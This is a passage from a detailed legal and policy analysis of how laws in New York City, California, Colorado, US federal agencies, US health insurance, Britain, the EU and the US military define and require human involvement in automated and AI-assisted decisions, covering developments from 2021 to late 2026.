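This also makes the published audits hard to interpret. They report an "impact ratio", which compares how often different groups succeed. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common threshold for suspecting discrimination. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided not to publish.

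A longer search found more audits but a similar pattern. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, up to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report said that more than 98 per cent used software to track applicants. Not all tracking software scores candidates, so the difference does not measure how many audits are missing, but it suggests that the law reaches only a small part of automated hiring.

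In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. When the auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

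The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violators without complaints. All 32 companies had published audits, so they had already accepted that the law might apply to them. Neither review covered employers that had decided they were exempt.

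Enforcement may become stricter under the existing definition. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The department had already promised to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. Inspectors could use these to see how much weight recruiters actually give a score.

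### California drops "facilitate" from its definition

California's privacy regulations let people opt out of some automated decisions and find out how a business made them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft, from late 2023, defined automated decision-making technology very broadly. It covered any system that used computation to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking", according to IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked*. A recruiter who looked at a score before deciding would have been using the technology, however carefully they read the application.

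Business groups asked California's privacy agency to make the right apply only to fully automated decisions. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs* defended the broad draft because it stopped businesses from using "humans as a loophole" by having someone approve a decision without doing the necessary work.

The agency narrowed the definition in stages over the next two years.

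| Version | Technology it covers |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Any system that makes, executes or facilitates a decision |
| November 2024 | Technology that executes or replaces a human decision, or "substantially" facilitates one by supplying a key factor |
| May 2025, adopted in July 2025 | Technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces a human decision |

The largest change came in May 2025, when the California Privacy Protection Agency removed "facilitate" altogether from the rules it had formally proposed in November 2024. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had objected that the agency was exceeding its legal authority and interfering with work by the legislature and the governor. Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged caution to avoid stifling the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Even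 after the change, according to a comment summarised in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, the rules seemed to cover decades-old business tools, such as software that determines who qualifies for a routine bonus.

Under the final text, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes, technology substantially replaces a human decision if the business uses the output "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must

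- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions are close to the European regulators' test for meaningful human involvement, and much stricter than a literal reading of "solely". A recruiter who rejects everyone below a cutoff score without opening their files has not analysed the other relevant information, so the business must comply with the regulations even if the recruiter had the power to override the score. The final rule therefore covers more than Metaverse Law indicated when it suggested that the narrower definition may cover only technology that operates without human review or override.

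The final definition still excludes much of what the broad drafts covered. A business is exempt if a recruiter reads each file but decides most cases by the score, even though the score is a key factor. The text also includes no test of how often the reviewer disagrees with the software, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on how often lenders followed the score.

The regulations tightened California law, but by less than the agency first proposed. Dropping "facilitate" from the drafts did not soften an existing rule, because the drafts never bound anyone. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A business covered by the rules can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision, in which case they reach a human only after the machine has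 decided.

Members of the agency's board accepted that the wording might need more work. One member, Alastair Mactaggart, said they could "always come back and reevaluate it", according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

### Colorado replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence"

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), was modelled on the EU's approach of regulating AI by risk. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, medical care and financial services. A system's output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. Careful human review therefore did not exempt a business, because a score can help a careful reviewer decide and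 can change the reviewer's mind.

Industry heavily criticized Colorado's AI law before it could take effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general then said he would not enforce the original law during the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

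On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals and replaces the 2024 law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in making the decision or affecting its outcome. The law's examples of such influence include ranking, scoring and recommending.

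Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes the new definition as narrower than the old one. The new definition excludes systems that process only publicly available or de-identified data. The difference is small for an employer that scores applicants, because having someone review the scores still does not exempt the employer from the rules.

The three definitions give different results for the same hiring software. In this example, the software scores each applicant out of 100 and the employer has a cutoff of 60.

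| What the recruiter does | New York City | California, 2025 text | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 without opening their files | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Reads every file, but gives the score more weight than anything else | Duties apply | Exempt | Duties apply |
| Reads every file, and gives the score less weight than work experience | Exempt | Exempt | Duties apply unless the score's role is trivial |

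Colorado's legislature cut the duties much more than the definition. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The replacement duties mostly concern information and individual rights. For example, an employer whose tool materially influenced a rejection must describe the tool's role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. Explaining a tool costs a company less than preventing it from discriminating, which may be one reason the broad definition survived.

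Under Colorado's privacy regulations, which took effect in 2023, people may opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions, but a business may refuse the request if a human meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the outcome. The regulations' term for this is "human involved automated processing". Processing with more superficial human review falls into a different category, and the business must honour the opt-out.

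### Federal agencies no longer have to offer a human alternative

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10 on how federal agencies may use AI. Its rules on people's rights applied when an AI system's output was a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone. Like the state definitions, this phrase made the duties depend on how much the AI contributed to the decision. But M-24-10 also contained requirements for human decision-making, including a right to choose a human instead of the AI.

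OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025, after President Trump ordered a revision. The replacement keeps the "principal basis" test but changes agencies' obligations to people.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify decisions that AI may not make without additional oversight | Agencies must provide oversight suitable for high-impact uses |
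| Appeal | Timely consideration by a human, where practicable | Timely review by a human, where practicable |
| Notice of a harmful decision | Agencies must notify the people affected | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human alternative | People may opt out of the AI, where practicable | Not among the minimum practices |

The oversight rule became looser because agencies no longer have to list the decisions that AI may not make alone. The written right to appeal changed little, but people may use it less, because someone who never learns that AI contributed to a refusal has little reason to ask for a human review.

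Removing the opt-out was the clearest softening. Under the 2024 policy, for example, an airport traveller could decline facial recognition and have an officer check their identity document. That policy already exempted AI used only to investigate crime, fraud or cyberattacks, and it let an agency's chief AI officer waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

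The Trump administration regarded the earlier policy as a bureaucratic barrier to using AI. The opt-out required an agency to staff a second process, even if few people chose it. An appeal costs less because only people with a complaint need a human. But an appeal comes after the decision, so it doesn't help a traveller who objects to the face scan itself. The waiver for undue hardship could have dealt with the most expensive cases without removing the right to opt out for everyone else.

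The opt-out had little time to make a difference. Agencies had to follow the minimum practices in M-24-10 from 1 December 2024, and OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 four months later. M-25-21 does not require agencies to offer a human alternative, though individual agencies may still offer one.

### Health insurers must leave denials to clinicians

Some states moved in the opposite direction on health insurance. Insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and software can do much of that work. California's Senate Bill 1120, which Newsom signed in September 2024, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's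 medical history and individual circumstances.

California's rule, which has applied since 1 January 2025, is a full human-decision requirement because an insurer cannot replace the clinician by publishing an audit or sending a notice. California law already provided that "no individual" except a qualified clinician could refuse care as medically unnecessary, but an insurer could have argued that this did not cover software. California closed that gap to keep the decision with a human. Australia's drafters changed "no official" in their migration law because of a similar gap, but they did so while allowing computers to decide.

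Insurers value such software because it is fast. The ban covers denials, delays and modifications, so software can arguably still approve a treatment immediately. This is less certain because a separate sentence reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians, and an approval is also a determination. If insurers may automate approvals, the rule mainly burdens refusals, where a mistake can leave a patient without treatment. The European Commission made the same distinction between approvals and refusals for loans in 1992.

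Other states passed similar laws in 2025 with different wording:

- **Texas** bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.
- **Arizona** requires a medical director to review a claim personally before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.
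- **Nebraska** provides only that an AI algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a scan, and a physician reads the patient's file for ten minutes before agreeing. This satisfies the Arizona rule if the physician reached an independent judgment, and it satisfies the Nebraska rule because the file was also a basis for the refusal. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. If the physician signs the refusal without opening the file, the refusal violates the Arizona rule. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the signature means the algorithm was not the sole basis. Companies have made the same argument about "solely" in Europe.

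## Britain rewrites Article 22 and the EU considers it, 2021–2026

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the European Union, so Article 22 stayed in force there as part of the "UK GDPR". In June 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs, whom the prime minister had asked for ways to cut regulation after Brexit, recommended removing the article. They argued that it made automating routine decisions with AI burdensome and costly. That September the government sought views on the idea in a consultation paper, *Data: a new direction*.

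Most respondents on this point opposed removing Article 22. The ICO warned that abolishing the right to human review would probably reduce trust in AI, and suggested that the government consider extending the article to partly automated decisions instead. In June 2022 the government dropped the idea, but announced that it would change Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards.

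Two Conservative bills, from July 2022 and March 2023, contained the new version of Article 22. Neither became law, the second because Parliament ran out of time before the 2024 election. The Labour government then put very similar provisions into its own bill, which became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* on 19 June 2025. Section 80 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

### What counts as human involvement

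Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Britain therefore no longer reads "solely" literally, and the ten-second loan refusal now counts as solely automated.

The definition made the text stricter, but it may not have changed the law much in practice, since European regulators had refused to count token human involvement since 2018. It also leaves "meaningful" undefined. The Act's only instruction for judging it is to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a score of 412 decided the refusal, that counts against the bank, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

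The instruction resembles the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, in which a credit score counted as a decision because lenders relied on it heavily. British courts may take that judgment into account but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. Article 22A also leaves open whether a credit agency makes a decision of its own when it calculates a score. If the agency does not, a British applicant can use the new articles only against the lender.

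### Permission by default

Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025) describes the old Article 22 as largely prohibiting solely automated decisions. The article allowed them only on the basis of contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent.

The new articles have no such list for ordinary personal data, and they don't expressly grant permission either. They restrict some decisions, require safeguards for all significant ones, and leave the rest to the general rules of data protection. Those rules require a legal ground for any use of personal data, but one of the grounds is the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests override them.

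A letting agency, for example, might want a program to reject prospective tenants based on their income and payment history. Under the old article, the agency had to show that automation was necessary for the tenancy contract or get each applicant's explicit consent. It can now rely on its interest in finding reliable tenants. This change softens the law more than any other in the Act, because most automated decisions no longer need a special justification.

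Article 22B keeps a prohibition for decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. Software alone may make such a decision only if

- the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case the use of the sensitive data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

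In one respect this is stricter than the old text. Previously, an insurer that needed an automated decision for a contract could use an applicant's medical records if the applicant explicitly consented to this. If the insurer also uses a credit report, the applicant must now consent to the use of that report as well, unless the insurer can show a substantial public interest.

Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground that the same Act created. Organisations can use this ground for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, and they don't have to weigh their own interests against the person's, as they usually would. Without the bar, they could have skipped both that weighing and the human decision.

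### The safeguards come afterwards

Article 22C applies to every significant decision that software makes alone using personal data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old article guaranteed human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, while a separate British statute set the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. The list of safeguards now also includes the duty to inform the person.

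Breaking Article 22B or 22C exposes an organisation to the higher of the UK GDPR's two levels of fines, as breaking Article 22 did.

Britain kept the human review that Brazil removed from its law in 2018. But the review may come only after the decision has taken effect, and Article 22C sets no deadline for it. If a rejected tenant's application is carefully reconsidered three weeks later, the landlord may already have let the home to someone else.

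The article also requires only "human intervention", without the word "meaningful" that Article 22A uses for the original decision. A court could well read in a similar standard, since a review that cannot change anything would make the right to contest pointless. But the Act's wording is more specific about the human involvement that exempts a decision from the rules than about the human review of decisions the rules cover.

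The reform may have the useful side effect of weakening the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, which Green criticised, because a company can now automate openly if it gives notice and provides a review service. But some companies will also no longer see a reason to pay clerks who did read the files.

### A minister may define the key terms

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, make regulations on three matters:

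1. whether there is "to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement in particular cases,
2. whether a type of decision has a "similarly significant" effect, and
3. what the safeguards must include.

Under the third power, the minister can only add to the safeguards or make them more specific. She or he may require extra measures, set rules on matters such as timing, or declare that certain measures are not good enough, but may not amend Article 22C.

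The other two powers can tighten or loosen the rule. Regulations could provide that a reviewer who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved. They could also provide that a trained employee who confirms a score always is, which would put the ten-second loan refusal outside the safeguards without changing Article 22A or what the clerk does. Used this way, the first power would work much like a deeming clause, except that it would treat a weak human contribution as a real one.

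Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot normally amend them. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for regulations that define "meaningful" involvement, since these could change which of their decisions need safeguards.

### Separate standards for police and intelligence services

Section 80 also rewrites the rules for law enforcement, which are in a different statute. Previously, police forces could make a solely automated decision only if a law required or authorised it. They now need such a law only if the decision uses sensitive data without the person's explicit consent. The police rules use the same test of meaningful human involvement, but cover only decisions with an adverse effect.

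The police may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as when telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This guarantee of human review is stronger than the one for loan or job applicants, who have to ask for a review. However, the suspect may not know about the decision and so cannot check whether the review took place.

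The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their rules now restrict only "entirely" automated decisions, meaning those made without "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Nobody has to use the opportunity, so a decision that an officer has thirty seconds to stop is not entirely automated, even if the officer is looking at another screen.

Parliament evidently understood the difference between the two standards, because the same section of the Act closes the gap that a literal reading of "solely" left for banks and employers but writes a similar one into the law for the intelligence services.

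### Objections, commencement and guidance

Critics told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that, except for decisions using sensitive data, it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. They also said the bill missed a chance to improve the safeguards and let a minister redefine the central concepts.

Ministers replied that the safeguards would apply to all significant decisions made by software alone, and that sensitive data would keep stronger protection. They said the powers would keep the law clear as technology changed, and that using them would require Parliament's approval. They promised that the ICO would write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

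The reply about safeguards does not answer the first objection, which is about the decision itself, because the safeguards apply only afterwards. In most cases, a person can no longer insist that a human decide from the start. The reply about the powers is stronger on why the minister should be able to tighten the definition, since new ways of staging a nominal review may well appear. It does not explain why the minister also needs the power to loosen the definition without a new Act.

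The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they do not apply to earlier decisions, so someone refused by a program in January 2026 can still rely on the old article. On 31 March the ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, which supplies much of the definition of "meaningful" that the Act leaves out. But courts do not have to follow the guidance, and regulations under Article 22D would override it.

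The law firm Hogan Lovells considers the new rules, together with looser limits on reusing data, the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit (*AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*).

### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, five months after the British Act became law, the European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The Commission presented the package as a way to cut costs while keeping the same standard of protection.

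The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The new paragraph 1 replaces people's right not to be subject to certain decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it meets one of three conditions. The conditions are still contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

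EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. It describes the first as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions, and says this weakens the article's role as a "structural safeguard".

That first change would have little practical effect. "May only where" forbids everything outside the three conditions, just as "may not unless" does. Since the SCHUFA judgment had already established that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, the same decisions would be lawful under either wording. The new wording is arguably clearer, because it rules out the old view that a company may automate decisions until somebody objects.

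The change could still matter in disputes about the three conditions. Courts tend to read exceptions to an individual right narrowly. If the article no longer stated such a right, a company could argue that courts should read the conditions more broadly. The Commission's explanatory recital supports that argument by emphasising that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met".

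Britain's change went much further than the Commission's proposal, although lawyers describe the two in similar terms. A letting agency in London that relies only on its legitimate interests could let a program reject tenants, whereas an agency in Paris would still need a contract, a law or explicit consent under the Commission's text.

### "Necessary" even if a human could decide

The second change is more important. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. A large employer might pass that test, but a small lender with forty applications a day might fail it, because two employees could do the work.

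The Commission's wording would let the small lender automate the decision as well. Under the recital, a company could leave a decision to software even if a human could make it.

Part of the necessity test would survive. According to the recital, a company that has several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. If a program that reads bank statements predicts repayment as well as one that also tracks the applicant's location, the lender should choose the first. The test would still limit how much data the software uses, but it would no longer protect human decision-making, because it would compare programs only with each other and not with a person.

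One reasonable argument for this change is that a strict necessity test can make the lawfulness of automation depend on a company's size and staffing, which have little to do with how well the software treats applicants. Applicants may also fare better with a consistent program than with two tired employees. But under the GDPR, a company that failed the test could already automate by asking for explicit consent and providing a human for anyone who declined, whereas the Commission's wording would let it automate without asking.

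The proposal would have kept the safeguards unchanged, so applicants could still obtain human intervention after a decision based on a contract. EU and British rules would have been similar on this point, with human intervention available on request but no general duty to provide it earlier.

### Support and criticism

Business groups mostly wanted the GDPR changes. When member states backed away from simplifying the regulation, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm NautaDutilh, reports a Commission estimate that the omnibus could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers the whole package, from cookies to cyberattack reporting, so it doesn't show how much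 the change to Article 22 would save.

Civil society groups rejected the package as deregulation. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the EDRi network, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and asks legislators to reject the entire omnibus.

The Commission had published no impact assessment. Many national delegations also complained about this repeatedly, especially for GDPR provisions that could affect fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). For Article 22, an assessment might have estimated how many decisions would lose their human decision-maker and how much money that would save. Without one, neither side had much evidence about the change.

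The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. They are the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to a Council of the EU note for a meeting on 24 April, several governments recommended using the opinion, and the Council's presidency took it into account in its second compromise text.

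### The change disappears and partly returns

The Council first removed the amendment to Article 22 in a compromise text that its presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated on 20 February 2026. The text also deleted a new definition of personal data. EDRi confirmed in March that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present". The Brussels news service Agence Europe headlined its report *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

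That verdict was premature, because the Council of the EU's draft negotiating position of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again included an amendment to Article 22. Its recital once more describes the article as a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, so the governments appear to have rejected the move to a conditional permission. But the recital keeps the more consequential of the Commission's two changes, at least as explanatory text, by stating that a company may automate a decision that a human could also make.

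| | GDPR in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A right, which the courts read as a prohibition | Permission on three conditions | A right with exceptions | Permission, except for sensitive data and some legal grounds |
| Can automation be "necessary" for a contract if a human could decide? | Not if a less intrusive method would work, in the regulators' view | Yes | Yes, according to the recital | Matters only for sensitive data |
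| Definition of "solely" | None | None | None | No meaningful human involvement |

The member states' ambassadors were due to approve the draft at the end of June. They took it off the agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech industry association AAVIT. More than 30 business associations had signed a joint appeal about the package. AAVIT welcomed the delay, which suggests that at least some supporters of simplification did not want a quick agreement on the text as it stood.

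Ireland took over the presidency in July. The ambassadors discussed its compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions. The governments revised the text between June and October, so the June wording on Article 22 indicates their thinking but may not be what they finally approved.

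As of December 2026, the European Parliament had not adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl reports that a position should follow in February. Parliament and the Council cannot negotiate until then. The Council's agreement therefore has no legal effect so far, and Article 22 reads as it did in 2016. The Commission's omnibus proposal and the Council's June draft would both soften the EU's human-decision requirement if they became law.

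### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has a rule on human involvement, Article 14. Whereas Article 22 limits the decisions that software may make alone, Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The high-risk category includes many systems used to recruit staff, assess creditworthiness or decide on access to essential services.

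The people who oversee such a system must be able to

- understand what it can and cannot do,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system.

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission had raised a similar concern about automation bias in 1992.

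Like the Pentagon's directive, Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but it does not specify how often they must do so. For most systems, no one has to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

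Article 14 could fill a gap in Article 22. A bank whose clerk spends twenty minutes on each file can keep its refusals outside Article 22, but its scoring system would still have to meet Article 14's design standard. The clerk would be more likely to know what a score of 412 means and when to distrust it.

### A postponement of sixteen months

The duties for high-risk systems in fields such as credit and recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, on AI, postponed them. The AI part moved much faster than the part on data protection. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2026), the Council voted on it on 29 June, and it has been in force since July.

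The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The final law sets fixed dates instead, according to NautaDutilh. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fixed dates are better for the people the systems assess, because further delays to the standards will not automatically delay the duties.

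Postponing the requirement softens it, even though Article 14 still requires the same kind of oversight. Under the AI Act, a bank that starts using a new scoring system in January 2027 does not yet have to ensure that its staff can understand or override it. The case for the delay is that companies cannot easily build to a standard that does not exist, and a rushed design might have given overseers little more than a stop button. But the duty to assign competent overseers depends less on technical standards, so legislators could have let it start on time.

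The same amendment weakened a general duty on AI literacy that already applied. Companies that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. According to NautaDutilh, they now only have to support the development of that knowledge. The more specific training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems will cover some of the same employees, but not before December 2027.

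The delay also gives companies more time to introduce systems that may never have to meet Article 14. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems that private companies already have on the market when the duties start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

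## The US military's human-judgment rule under revision, 2025–2026

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it far more easily than the EU can change Article 22. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive. As of early December 2026, the latest public version was still the one from 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

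### Contracts for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on speeding up the military's use of AI. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes the memorandum's goal of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The memorandum did not amend Directive 3000.09, but it required that, within 180 days, the department's contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use".

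Such a clause overrides any requirement for human decisions in a supplier's terms, leaving only the law and the department's policies as limits. American law does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so the main limit specific to such weapons is the directive, which the department can rewrite.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had terms that excluded their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

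Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that attacks without an operator's involvement. Their approval would not have been enough under Anthropic's terms to let Claude run such a weapon.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The contract language OpenAI published bars the department from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the directive, which requires weapons to allow for human judgment but does not require human control of each attack.

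The Pentagon had a serious argument in this dispute. Voters elect the government, not its suppliers, and a commander can hardly plan an operation around conditions that vary by software company. But if only the department's policies limit the use of AI in weapons, the department writes, interprets and waives its own rules. A supplier may also know better than the Pentagon where a model fails. Legislation would partly answer the objections to both supplier conditions and department policy, since Congress is elected and the Pentagon cannot rewrite a statute.

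### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore can't enforce a condition about human approval by switching off its model. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

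The memorandum ordered the defence secretary, whom it calls the Secretary of War, to issue the updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The stated purpose was the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and the authority of those who run operations. The memorandum does not require the department to either keep or drop the standard of human judgment.

Other passages suggest what the president wanted. The memorandum says that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, and it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. Senior review of autonomous weapons is an obvious candidate for removal. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. A department that followed both instructions might shorten the approval process and keep the technical tests unchanged.

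The department must now review the directive every year, after substantively revising it only once in its first thirteen years. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, which is a good reason for regular review. But each review is also an opportunity to soften the rule. A weapon can take more than a year to develop, so its designers might start under one version of the directive and seek approval to field it under another.

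### Human oversight in the two memoranda

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024, together with its "associated guidance". Biden's memorandum aimed to promote AI in national security while protecting "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained the specific rules about human involvement and prohibited several uses of AI unless a person took part.

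| Subject | Biden memorandum and framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Left in force | Update within 90 days, then yearly review |
| Estimates of civilian casualties before an attack | AI only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for the estimates | No rule |
| Nuclear weapons | A human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions | No rule |
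| AI systems in general | Human oversight of high-impact uses | Systems must be "controllable"; commanders and agency heads stay accountable |

NSPM-11 uses the words "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. The closest of its own requirements is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify that a person must do the monitoring, so a second program monitoring the first might satisfy it.

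Under the passage on accountability, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for meeting the memorandum's obligations at every level of command. However, the obligations in that passage concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not attacks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also promises clear lines of accountability.

The framework's repeal matters most for uses that the directive does not cover. Before bombing a bridge, for example, planners might use software to estimate how many civilians will be nearby. The framework allowed this only if trained people oversaw the estimate and took responsibility for it. Military procedures may still require this, and the law of war still obliges commanders to weigh civilian harm, but the repeal softened the rules by removing the presidential requirement.

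A replacement could restore some of it. NSPM-11 called for a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The policy is to align with M-25-21, the civilian memorandum that requires human oversight of high-impact uses, only "to the extent appropriate," which leaves its drafters free to omit the oversight requirement.

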